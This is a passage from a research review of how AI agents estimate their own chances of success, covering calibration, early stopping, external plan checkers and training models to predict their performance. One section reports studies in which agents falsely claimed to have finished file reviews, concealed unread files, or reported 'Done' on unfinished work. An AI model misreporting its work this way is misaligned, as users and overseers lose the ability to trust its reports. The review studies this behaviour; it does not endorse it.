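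Confidence usually fell during the attempts, whereas Barkan's team found that it rose in the Sonnet models. This could be because Barkan's models judged their own work as they did it, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy of the model to look for signs of confusion in work it hadn't done. But the falling estimates were hardly more useful than the rising ones, because they fell about equally on successes and failures. Claude's even fell slightly more on successes. An agent that stopped when its confidence dropped would therefore have abandoned attempts that were going to succeed as well as those that were going to fail.

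Asking the reviewer to find bugs, instead of asking whether the patch was correct, lowered the estimates by 12 to 15 percentage points. One patch, which also failed, added a single line so that a library website would fetch a new identifier. The ordinary reviewer thought this looked right and gave it 85%. The bug-finding reviewer gave it 25%, because it noticed that another function would still leave the identifier out of the page's output.

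Lowering an overconfident model's estimates automatically improves their calibration, so Kaddour and colleagues checked whether bug-finding also made the models better at telling good patches from bad ones. GPT's estimates fell by the same amount on both, and simple rescaling would have calibrated them better. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more on the bad patches, which suggests that the search found real problems, although neither difference was statistically significant. The search also cost more than twice as much as an ordinary review.

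### Whether early stopping saves anything

Models often recognise failure too late to save much effort. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded attempts by five models at puzzles, information searches, software tasks and warehouse management. They then replayed each attempt turn by turn and asked the same model either to estimate how much more budget it would need or to declare the task impossible. On attempts that ended in failure, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. In every combination of model and task, they also underestimated the budget they still needed more often than they overestimated it, which further biased them towards continuing.

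Although these warnings came late, ending each attempt the first time the model output "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed attempts, depending on the model. It would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, so whether the saving is worth it depends on the value of a success.

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, work out when monitoring pays for itself. Suppose that stopping early avoids a share $g$ of the original spending, the monitoring costs a share $m$ of it, and the monitor wrongly ends a share $r$ of the successful runs. The cost per success is then multiplied by

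$$\frac{1-g+m}{1-r},$$

which is a saving only if $g > m + r$.

General-purpose models often fail this test when they monitor coding agents. Claude Opus 5 was the best of six models at recognising failing runs, with an AUROC of 0.75 on one set of tasks. Stopping the runs it flagged avoided 16% of the spending, but its checks cost 45% as much as the runs, so the cost per success rose by about a third. On a set of more expensive tasks, the same monitor reduced the cost per success by 26.5%. Liang and colleagues also trained small models to forecast failure, and these were far cheaper to run.

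The agent's activations may provide a warning earlier and with less computation. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that linear probes could predict eventual failure from the first round of interaction, well before methods that only watch the agent's behaviour. But as with the probes of Lugoloobi and colleagues, the agent may not use the signal that researchers can read.

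### Reports of work that never happened

An agent that wrongly says its rewrite works may have misjudged its ability, but one that claims to have read a file it never opened has misreported what it did. The agent can avoid the second error without forecasting anything, because the text the model is working from already includes a record of the agent's actions.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, built a test called OverclaimBench to measure this kind of misreporting. They asked agents based on twelve models to review collections of files, such as a billing system's code or a set of mathematical proofs, and to report how they had done it. All the files fitted within each model's memory limit. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's record.

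The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. They falsely claimed to have finished in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%. The share of incomplete reviews in which the agent misled the user in either way ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Smyth and colleagues designed long, demanding reviews because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates don't apply to agents' work in general.

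Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but their users knew to look further.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents for reports that look successful without checking whether they did the work. If so, better knowledge of its own abilities would not make an agent's reports more honest. The problem also affects plans shared by several agents. When the researchers required agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents, the agents read more files, but at least 83% of the incomplete reviews were still misleading. A planner that relies on such reports will overestimate its progress even if its own judgment is good.

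Some reports fall between the two kinds of error. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the user's request was still unfinished. The agent may have misunderstood what finishing required. Overstated success of this general kind made up 69% of the unfaithful claims in the study.

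Misreporting could also inflate the success estimates in other experiments, if a model gives a high number to make its work look good. It probably can't explain all of the overconfidence, because the reviewers in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues were judging a patch they had not written. In a smaller comparison on 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini were each overconfident about both models' patches. GPT rated its own model's patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own.

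### Does recovery need self-knowledge?

The Cornell robot recovered by using a model of itself, but an agent can often find an error by looking at its surroundings. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues analysed, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the contradiction. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of all the runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the false belief behind the error, so the same problem came back. These percentages are rough because a language model did the analysis, and they don't report checking its results against human judgement.

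One remedy is for a model to criticise its own plans, but early results were discouraging. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Valmeekam and colleagues in which models approved many wrong plans. It also cites an experiment by Stechly and colleagues on Blocksworld, a puzzle about moving stacked blocks into a given arrangement. Self-critique raised the share of correct plans from 40% to 55%, while feedback from a program that could recognise a correct plan raised it to 87%. When Stechly and colleagues disguised the puzzle with misleading names, self-critique lowered the share from 4% to zero.

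Bohnet and colleagues got much better results with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024. The model wrote a plan, criticised it, and tried again up to ten times. With five votes on each critique, the share of correct Blocksworld plans rose from 49.8% to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% it reached with feedback from a reliable checker. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the models and prompts differ.

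The gain depended on how the model checked its plans. The critique prompt listed the puzzle's rules, with instructions to check in order that each action was possible and write down the resulting state. On a harder version of the puzzle, this raised accuracy from about 56% to 79.5%. When Bohnet and colleagues removed the rules and these instructions and only asked the model to verify the plan, accuracy rose by just one percentage point or so. The model improved by applying the puzzle's rules, which gave it no information about its own strengths and weaknesses. The bug-finding reviews may have helped for a similar reason, since they also directed the model to specific faults.

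An external program can apply such rules more reliably. In *GAVEL*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had language models plan household tasks for a simulated robot. Their system keeps a graph of the objects in the house, along with the requirements and effects of nine basic actions. It checks each plan against the graph before the robot moves. If a plan has the robot grasp an object that is out of reach, GAVEL inserts a step to move to the object first. If the remedy isn't obvious, it prompts the language model for a new plan, with a description of the problem.

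On 100 long tasks, plans by the small model Qwen3-8B succeeded 41.2% of the time. Telling the model what was wrong and letting it try again raised this to 76.4%. Automatic repairs without a second try achieved almost the same, at 76.2%, and the full system reached 91.8%. Larger models benefited too, as results on 100 instructions that each combined several tasks show:

| Model | Success alone | Success with GAVEL |
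|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.4% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.6% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.6% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 38.6% | 99.4% |

With the check, the smallest model did about twice as well as the best model without it. None of the language models had to become better at judging itself.

The scores were near-perfect partly because, in the simulation, an action works whenever its modelled requirements hold. The graph leaves out whether the robot's arm can reach an object without hitting something. The researchers had also written some knowledge of the robot into the graph in advance, such as that its gripper must be free before it can grasp, so the language model didn't need to supply it.

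An external check can replace an agent's own judgment about whether a step is allowed, whether a test passes, which files it opened, or whether it has reached a precisely specified goal. But it can't replace an estimate of what the agent will be able to do next. If a test shows that a rewrite is broken, an agent that completes most such repairs may do best to continue, while one that completes few should stop.

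A separate monitor could supply that estimate, but it would need information about the particular agent. Liang and colleagues trained their small monitor only on runs by GPT models. At the eighth step on SWE-bench Verified, it had an AUROC of 0.63 for GPT-5.6 Luna but 0.58 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which suggests that the signs of a failing attempt differ between agents.

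## Whether training self-assessment makes an agent more capable

Suppose a developer adds an exercise to the coding agent's training in which the agent states its chance of success before each rewrite and earns a reward if the estimate proves accurate. Over time, its estimates improve. If training self-assessment also makes the agent more capable, its rewrites will improve too.

Training an agent to assess itself could make it more capable in three ways. The developer could use the agent's estimates to choose better practice tasks, so that the agent spends less time on rewrites it always completes or always fails. The agent could use the estimates while it works, for example by reading the documentation only before steps it is likely to get wrong. Even if neither uses the estimates, learning to make them could teach the agent something about rewrites, much as a student may learn what makes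 exam questions hard by predicting which ones they will get wrong.

To choose better practice, an agent needs only a good forecast of its results, which could come from another system. If the agent spends its effort better, that also supports the use claim, because the agent is acting on what it knows about itself. If training self-assessment improves performance even when the agent doesn't use its estimates, that would suggest that predicting success and succeeding rely on overlapping skills.

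Four experiments have used self-assessment in different ways. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (*MAGELLAN*, 2025) used success estimates to decide what an agent should practise. Qiao, Qiu and colleagues (*Agentic Knowledgeable Self-awareness*, 2025) used a method called KnowSelf to teach agents to judge at each step whether to act, think again or look something up. Kim, Jang and Yang (*Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models*, 2026) used a method called MAPR, which rewards models for predicting how they will do on mathematics questions. Hathidara (*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, 2026) rewarded an agent throughout each task for accurately estimating whether it would finish.

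| Method | What the model predicts | How it learns to predict | Who uses the prediction | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPR | Its pass rate, the length of a correct answer and useful concepts | Reward for matching the results of 16 attempts | Nobody in the basic version; the training program in a faster one | Same training, with rewards only for correct answers |
| MAGELLAN | Its chance of success at each goal | Fitting to the outcomes of recent attempts | The program that picks practice goals | Same agent with random goals or simpler records of progress |
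| KnowSelf | Whether it can act, must reflect or needs knowledge | Imitating labelled steps, then preferring right outputs to its own wrong ones | The agent, at every step | Other training methods, with no knowledge or with knowledge at every step |
| Hathidara's method | Its chance of finishing the current attempt | Reward for matching the final outcome | Nobody during training | Same training without the reward for accuracy |

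### Choosing what to practise

The MAGELLAN agent plays Little-Zoo, a text game about picking up objects and growing plants and animals. Growing a carrot takes four actions, because the agent has to fetch water for the seed. Growing a lion takes at least ten, because the agent has to grow a plant, feed it to a herbivore and feed the herbivore to the baby lion. In the main experiment, 80% of the 25,000 goals were impossible, often because the scene lacked something necessary, and only 0.1% involved carnivores. An agent that picks goals at random therefore wastes most of its practice on impossible goals and rarely tries to grow a carnivore.

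To choose better goals, Gaven and colleagues trained an estimator, a second version of the agent's language model that reads a goal $g$ and outputs the agent's chance of success, $C_\theta(g)$. It learns from the outcomes of the agent's last 5,000 attempts. The program also keeps older versions of the estimator and compares the newest version with one from $N$ updates earlier:

$$\text{learning progress}(g) = \left|C_{\theta_t}(g) - C_{\theta_{t-N}}(g)\right|.$$

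The agent practises each goal in proportion to this number, apart from a share of goals that the program picks at random. This share starts at 100% and falls to 20%. With invented estimates for four goals, the non-random practice would divide up like this:

| Goal | Earlier estimate | Current estimate | Learning progress | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the desk | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 2% |
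| Grow a carrot | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 73% |
| Grow a cow | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 24% |
| Grow a lion without water | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% |

The agent practices the desk and the waterless lion little or not at all because its chances of succeeding at them have stopped changing. Since the formula doesn't account for the direction of change, the agent also returns to goals it is beginning to forget.

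After 500,000 attempts, the MAGELLAN agent succeeded at least 90% of the time at all four kinds of goal: picking things up, growing plants, growing herbivores and growing carnivores. Agents that practised random goals did not reach this level. Neither did agents that recorded progress separately for each goal, because they could not use a result on one goal to estimate their progress on similar ones. An agent whose designers had grouped the goals beforehand, with the impossible ones in a separate group, learned faster than the MAGELLAN agent, so the estimator's main benefit was that it made this expert sorting unnecessary.

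It did so by generalising. On goals new to the agent, its estimates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for the expert groups and 0.53 for separate records, which set the success rate of any new goal to zero. It was least accurate on carnivores, where its average error was 0.30.

This is good evidence that success estimates can improve practice, because the agents were the same and made the same number of attempts, and Gaven and colleagues repeated each training run eight times. However, training the estimator takes some extra computation, which a count of attempts leaves out. The result is weaker evidence of a link inside the agent, because MAGELLAN uses the estimates to choose what the agent practices but never gives them to the policy.

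The estimator and the policy start from the same language model but train separate sets of added weights. When Gaven and colleagues made them share those weights, the agent learned more slowly and did not master the carnivores, which the estimator came to treat as impossible. If learning to predict success directly improved the agent's skills, sharing should have helped. However, the model had only 248 million parameters (trainable numbers), and a larger network might have enough capacity to learn both tasks.

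The faster version of MAPR also uses predictions to choose practice. It trains models with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts each question several times and training reinforces the attempts that beat the group's average. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, none of them beats the average, so the model learns nothing from their correctness. For a question that the model solves with probability $p$, this happens with probability

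$$p^{16} + (1-p)^{16},$$

which is 85% for a question that it solves 99% of the time. The faster version skips questions that the model confidently predicts it will always or never solve, and it cuts off answers that run well past their predicted length. Kim and colleagues report that it matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO 1.28 times as fast. It ended up slightly less accurate than basic MAPR, so here the predictions saved computation without making the final model better.

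### Using the estimate while acting

KnowSelf teaches an agent to recognise when it needs help. Qiao and colleagues took recorded correct solutions to household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated home, and asked an untrained agent for the next action at every step. If its first try matched the recording, they labelled the step as one where the agent could act without help. If only the second try matched, they labelled the step as needing reflection, and if neither did, as needing knowledge, meaning an entry from a small collection of advice about the environment.

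The agent first learned to imitate the labelled steps, which included special markers for reflection and for requesting knowledge. It then learned to prefer the right outputs to its own wrong ones. When the trained agent writes the marker for knowledge, another module chooses an entry and adds it to the agent's text. This is the decision about asking for help described earlier, but the agent makes it at each step and without stating a probability.

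With Llama-8B as the underlying model, the KnowSelf agent completed 84.3% of the tasks and requested outside knowledge at only 15% of its actions. Two methods that provided knowledge at every step completed 75.4% and 77.6%. The best competing method on the same model, ETO, completed 78.4%. It learns by trial and error and uses no outside knowledge.

KnowSelf's lead over ETO could be luck, since it amounts to only eight of 134 tasks (113 successes against 105). But KnowSelf also came first with a smaller model, Gemma-2B, and with both models on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where it beat ETO by 3.2 and 1.9 points.

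In comparisons between versions of KnowSelf, agents that received knowledge at every step did worse than agents that asked for it selectively, which suggests that irrelevant advice can distract an agent. Agents that could reflect but not ask for knowledge also did better than agents that only imitated the recorded actions. So part of the gain comes from the reflections, and some of them might have helped at any step. Researchers could isolate the value of knowing when to get help by giving another agent the same amount of reflection and advice at random steps.

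The labels are also imperfect measures of what the agent can do. Any action that differs from the recording counts as a failure, even if it would have worked. The labels also describe the agent before training, and it may no longer need help with the same steps afterwards. Zeng and colleagues faced this second problem when they trained models to predict their own behaviour. They found no significant benefit from updating the labels during training, but their training changed the models only slightly.

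In the most promising test for planning, Qiao and colleagues trained agents on three simpler kinds of household task and tested them on three harder kinds. ETO completed 5.9% of the tasks of one harder kind and none of the other two. KnowSelf outperformed the strongest prompting-only method on all three. An agent that knows when to reflect or ask for help can apparently handle some tasks that its training didn't cover.

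### A side benefit from predicting

In the basic version of MAPR, nobody uses the predictions, so any gain must come from learning to make them. During training, the model answers each question 16 times and separately writes eight predictions about it, each with three parts. The reward is the average of the scores for the three parts.

The first part is the model's pass rate. If $\hat p$ is the prediction and $p$ the share of the 16 answers that were right, the score is

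$$0.01^{|p-\hat p|}.$$

A perfect prediction scores 1, and one that is off by half scores 0.1. The second part is the predicted length of a correct answer, which scores 1 if it falls between the lengths of the shortest and longest correct answers and 0 otherwise. The third is a list of useful mathematical concepts, scored by the share that appear in more correct than incorrect answers.

The control models had the same reinforcement learning without the predictions. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for the Qwen models and on four for the other models, which could solve almost none of the problems in the remaining two.

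| Model | Ordinary training | With MAPR | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.5% | 49.5% | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2% | 55.7% | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.8% | 60.6% | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.3% | 34.1% | 1.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.8% | 35.4% | 1.6 |

Kim and colleagues give the gain for Qwen3-4B as 13.04%, but their own averages imply 7.0 percentage points, or a relative increase of 16%.

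Extra computation probably doesn't explain these gains. The predictions made up 15.5% of the text the Qwen models generated in training, but MAPR still did better than ordinary training when Kim and colleagues compared them after equal amounts of time.

The size of the largest gain is doubtful, though. Qwen3-4B gained only 1.2 points when 0.01 in the formula was replaced with 0.005. That change to the formula is small, since a prediction that is off by one eighth would score 0.52 instead of 0.56. The sharp drop in the gain suggests that results may vary a lot from one training run to the next. The reported error margins don't measure that variation, because they cover repeated answers by the same trained model. Qwen3-8B was much less sensitive to the change in the formula.

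It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from self-knowledge. Two of the three scores depend on what correct answers look like, so the model may learn mathematics from them. When Kim and colleagues gave an ordinarily trained Qwen3-8B hints made up of concepts the MAPR model had predicted, its average accuracy rose from 51.2% to 54.1%, more than half the way to the MAPR model's 55.7%. Hints did not raise the MAPR model's own average. The researchers had selected concepts that scored well in the third part of the reward, so these hints may have been unusually good. Still, much of what the MAPR model learned may have been which ideas suit which questions.

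Kim and colleagues argue that better self-prediction directly improves performance, because answer accuracy rose more steeply with the prediction reward than with the number of training steps. But part of the prediction reward itself depends on answer accuracy. For instance, the score for predicting length is zero if all 16 answers are wrong, however good the prediction. A model can therefore earn a higher prediction reward by solving more questions, without getting better at self-prediction.

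Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler test in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They trained three small Qwen2.5 models with rewards only for correctly judging whether their own finished answers to mathematics questions were right. Control models trained for the same number of steps with rewards for correct answers. A third group alternated between the two kinds of training. The table shows average accuracy at solving questions on six benchmarks.

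| Model size | Trained to solve | Trained to judge | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% |

Models trained only to judge were about as good at solving questions as models trained to solve them. They also wrote much shorter solutions, with the largest model using about a quarter as many tokens. Training to judge made models much better at recovering when Chen and colleagues gave them partial solutions with planted mistakes. This training may therefore improve solving by helping models check their work more effectively as they go.

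Ordinary training may have been easy to match, at least for the smallest model. In another test on four of the benchmarks, each model's final answer was its most common one over many attempts. The untrained model and the one trained to solve problems both averaged about 23%, while the one trained to judge answers averaged 25%. Training to judge also takes extra computation, because the model must first produce the answers it will judge.

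How researchers combine solving and judging in training also affects accuracy. When they mixed the two within each training step, the largest model's accuracy fell to 37.2%, below that of the model trained only to solve.

Even here, the models may have learned to check mathematics in general. After training to judge its own answers, the smallest model also judged another model's solutions correctly 62% of the time, up from 46%. This fits Zeng and colleagues' finding that trained models had no consistent advantage at predicting themselves. A useful control would reward a model for predicting a different model's results on the same questions. If its accuracy rose just as much, the benefit would come from learning to recognise difficult questions or any model's errors.

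### Rewarding accurate forecasts during a task

A finished answer can be checked line by line, whereas an agent partway through a task has to forecast work that it hasn't done. Hathidara trained a Qwen2.5 agent with 7 billion parameters to do this in ALFWorld. With every action, the agent gave its chance of eventually completing the task. It made six attempts at each task, and training scored every estimate $c$ against the final outcome $Y$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

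$$r = 1 - (c-Y)^2.$$

This is one minus the squared error in the Brier score. An agent earns the most from it, on average, by giving its true chance of success. If that chance is $p$, the agent earns $1-(1-c)^2$ with probability $p$ and $1-c^2$ with probability $1-p$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = 1 - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = 1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2.$$

The agent controls only the last term, which is smallest when $c=p$. An agent with a 30% chance of success earns 0.79 on average if it reports 30%, 0.75 if it reports 50%, and 0.70 if it reports 0%.

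Other plausible rewards lack this property. If the reward were $1-|c-Y|$, the same agent would earn 0.58 on average by saying 30% and 0.70 by saying zero, so training would push it towards false certainty. MAPR mostly avoids this problem by scoring predictions against the pass rate over 16 attempts, which is usually close to the true chance of success. Its formula would have the same problem if it used a single attempt.

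Hathidara trained four versions of the agent, all with an extra term in the reward to keep the estimates spread out. One version added $0.1 \times 4c(1-c)$, a small bonus for estimates near the middle. The best answer is then no longer $p$ but

$$c = \frac{p+0.2}{1.4},$$

which turns a true chance of 6% into an estimate of about 19%.

The average calibration error of all four versions fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while that of a control agent without the reward for accuracy stayed at 0.43. Much of this improvement came from reporting lower confidence, which fell on average from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The agent completed only about 20% of its attempts, and because failed attempts last longer, only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful ones. An agent that reported 5.7% confidence at every step would therefore have had almost no calibration error.

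The trained estimates became more informative over the first three steps, where AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. To find out why, Hathidara separated comparisons between different tasks from comparisons between attempts at the same task. The agent improved mainly at recognising which tasks it would fail, and it recognised them earlier, from its first action. It did not measurably improve at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such an agent would be better at deciding when to decline a task, but not at deciding when to abandon a failing attempt.

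Even for choosing tasks, the gain was mixed. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. But picking the half of the tasks with the highest average early confidence would have given a success rate of 35% or 36%, no higher than before training.

Task success barely changed. The untrained agent completed 20.1% of its attempts, the control agent 18.8% and the four trained versions between 18.9% and 20.3%. Learning to make accurate estimates therefore did not reduce the agent's skill, but it also did not bring the improvement in skill that MAPR and training to judge seemed to produce.

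This is only weak evidence against a side benefit. All the training runs also rewarded success directly, and that didn't raise the success rate either. Training too short or too weak to improve the agent's skills through direct reward would probably not have improved them indirectly. The MAPR models also reasoned at length before each prediction, which gave them more chance to learn what makes a question hard.

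In TextWorld, another text game, success did rise, from 14.6% to 26.2%. But the agent was also rewarded directly for success, which could explain the increase, so the result doesn't show that forecasting helped. The agent also got better at telling apart attempts at the same task during the first few steps, though Hathidara could not tell whether this came from the accuracy reward or from more consistent formatting of the estimates.

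### From small models to long plans

The clearest signs of a side benefit come from mathematics, but mathematics is an imperfect substitute for planning. A model solving an equation chooses steps towards a goal, but it can write down any step and cross it out. An agent rewriting a library has to carry out each step with skills that may fail, and may be unable to undo the result. When Kim and colleagues tested their 14-billion-parameter model outside mathematics, MAPR's gain was 1.1 points in both logic and science and 0.6 in programming. Chen and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to planning.

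The other three experiments used tasks with many steps, but the steps were simple commands such as picking up an object. None of the agents had to write its own subgoals for a large project, where an agent's knowledge of its own capabilities should matter most.

All the agents were also small by current standards, and the benefit may shrink as models grow. MAPR removed 12% of Qwen3-4B's errors, but 9% of the errors made by the 8B and 14B models. Hathidara repeated the ALFWorld training with a 14-billion-parameter model. Its success rate rose from 36.9% to 38.1% and its AUROC from 0.70 to 0.73, but the test was too small to show that either change was real.

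Zeng and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, and training still improved the models' predictions about themselves at that size. Their main results measure those predictions, not success at other tasks. In small trials of practical uses, such as writing better prompts, the models' reports about themselves had only small effects. No independent group seems to have repeated any of the four main experiments on a frontier agent.

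Longer tasks would also provide fewer outcomes to learn from. MAPR scores each prediction against 16 attempts, which is easy when an attempt is a page of mathematics. If an attempt is a week of programming, scoring one prediction takes 16 weeks of an agent's work. A developer who already trains the agent on such projects gets the outcomes anyway, but each week of work still produces only one success or failure. Estimates made at many points during that week would all be scored against that one outcome, so they would provide much less independent evidence than the same number of estimates from separate projects.

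## Whether more capable agents assess themselves better

An agent might learn what it can do by practicing difficult tasks, even if nobody trains it to estimate its own abilities. Whether it does depends partly on what the training rewards.

Reinforcement learning for mathematics and programming usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else. A coding agent that claims a 99% chance of success before every rewrite gets the same reward as one that states its true chances, so training can improve the rewrites without improving the estimates. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this kind of reward also gives a lucky guess as much as a confident correct answer, and "I don't know" as little as a mistake. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students who guess in an exam because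 a blank answer gets no marks.

The incentive changes if the agent may decline and a failed attempt has a penalty. Suppose the coding agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of its rewrites and 20% of the time on the other half. A success earns 1, declining earns 0, and a failure loses $\lambda$. An attempt is therefore worthwhile when its chance of success is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The last column shows how much more an agent earns if it can tell the two kinds of rewrite apart than if it must treat them alike.

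| Penalty $\lambda$ | Cutoff | Attempt all | Decline all | Choose by kind | Gain from telling them apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 80% | −1.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 91% | −3.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent gains nothing from knowing which rewrites will fail if there is no penalty, or if the penalty is so large that even the easier rewrites aren't worth attempting.

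This suggests that practice at planning should improve self-assessment only where misjudging one's ability lowers the reward. The penalty can be implicit. For example, an agent with a limited budget may use it all on a rewrite it can't finish, when a patch would have earned the reward. But this penalty affects how the agent chooses plans, not the confidence it states, so an agent could learn to choose well and still say 99% every time. Training might also improve estimates by accident, for example by teaching the agent to check its work.

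### What training for success alone does

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested almost exactly this incentive. They trained separate copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles about characters who either always lie or always tell the truth. Each copy could answer "I don't know", and each received a different penalty for a wrong answer.

With no penalty, the copy of the model almost never declined to answer and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1 to 5, the copies got less than 2% wrong, and they declined 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles but 60% to 95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, the copy declined every puzzle. The copy with a penalty of 10 at one stage declined 97% of the easy puzzles but later went back to answering most of them, so it had not simply lost the ability to solve them.

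A larger model showed a similar but weaker pattern on competition mathematics. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, while the model declined to answer about a third of the problems.

The unpenalised copies had the same kind of practice, so practice alone did not teach them to decline selectively. The experiment is weaker evidence that the penalised copies learned about themselves, because the hard puzzles were more complex and a rule such as "decline complicated puzzles" would produce much the same pattern. The models also reasoned about each puzzle before declining it, so they weren't judging their chances in advance.

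Damani and colleagues studied stated confidence by training Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples. One version rewarded only correct answers. The other also subtracted the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer was correct, 0 if not), as in the Brier score. The table gives results on these questions and, in brackets, averages over six other datasets.

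| | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% (53.3%) | 0.54 (0.54) | 0.53 (0.40) |
| Reward for success only | 63.0% (53.9%) | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.46) |
| Reward for success and accurate confidence | 62.1% (56.2%) | 0.69 (0.68) | 0.03 (0.21) |

Training for success alone reduced the calibration error on the practised questions from 0.53 to 0.37, but probably only because the model gave more right answers. A model that always gives 100% confidence has an AUROC of 0.50 and a calibration error of one minus its accuracy, which is exactly 0.37 here and 0.46 on the other datasets. The trained model therefore seems to have stated near-total confidence in every answer. Asking it to analyse its uncertainty first reduced the error only to 0.34. The agent that Hathidara trained without a reward for accurate forecasts also stayed as overconfident as before.

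Training that rewards only success can also make overconfidence worse. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and found that its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. On a set of competition problems, their measure of overconfidence rose from 0.31 to 0.36. They attribute this to the reward for complete solutions, which a model can maximize by putting all its probability on one correct solution. It may then be just as certain on a similar question where that solution is wrong. In their proof, they treat this concentration on one solution as the only optimum, but any mixture of correct solutions earns the same reward.

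The model's internal representation of errors may not change much either. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined a model with about a billion parameters at 13 points during success-only training on school mathematics. They planted mistakes in the reasoning and trained probes to detect them from the model's activations. The probes' AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, with no clear change. Training did not make this model better at recognising faulty reasoning, though a larger model trained on more varied work might learn more.

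An agent's habit of always answering could carry over to its use of tools. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, cites experiments by Yin and colleagues in which training on school mathematics, without tools, made models more likely to call tools that were unavailable. Ravikumar interprets this to mean that rewarding only numerical answers teaches a model to commit to an answer even when it should decline.

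### Why studies of reasoning models disagree

Much of the training for mathematics and programming produces reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. Studies of whether these models assess themselves better seem to have conflicting results.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets that include questions without a definite answer, such as how much medicine to give a dog whose weight is missing. Two reasoning models declined unanswerable questions 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from, and did worse even on mathematics and science. Giving one of them more room to reason raised its accuracy, but it declined no more often, and on one dataset less often. The researchers also tested the Tülu models after each stage of training. The earlier stages improved abstention on most kinds of question, but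 the final stage, which rewarded verifiably correct results, reduced it.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite for stated confidence. It compared six reasoning models with ordinary counterparts on six datasets, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. In one pair of GLM models with similar accuracy on trivia questions, the reasoning model had a calibration error of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.08 and 0.68 for its counterpart. The count of 33 may be slightly too high, because the results tables give identical figures for two reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, which suggests a copying error.

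Both studies included a model from the DeepSeek R1 Distill series, so different kinds of training probably don't explain the disagreement. Differences between the tasks explain part of it. Yoon and colleagues used questions that have answers, so a model only had to judge whether its own answer was right. AbstentionBench often requires a model to notice that the question is flawed, and the reasoning models tended to invent the missing information. Similarly, a coding agent could know how often its rewrites work but fail to notice that the owner never said which version of the library to replace. The fall in abstention is therefore only partly evidence about how well models know their own capabilities.

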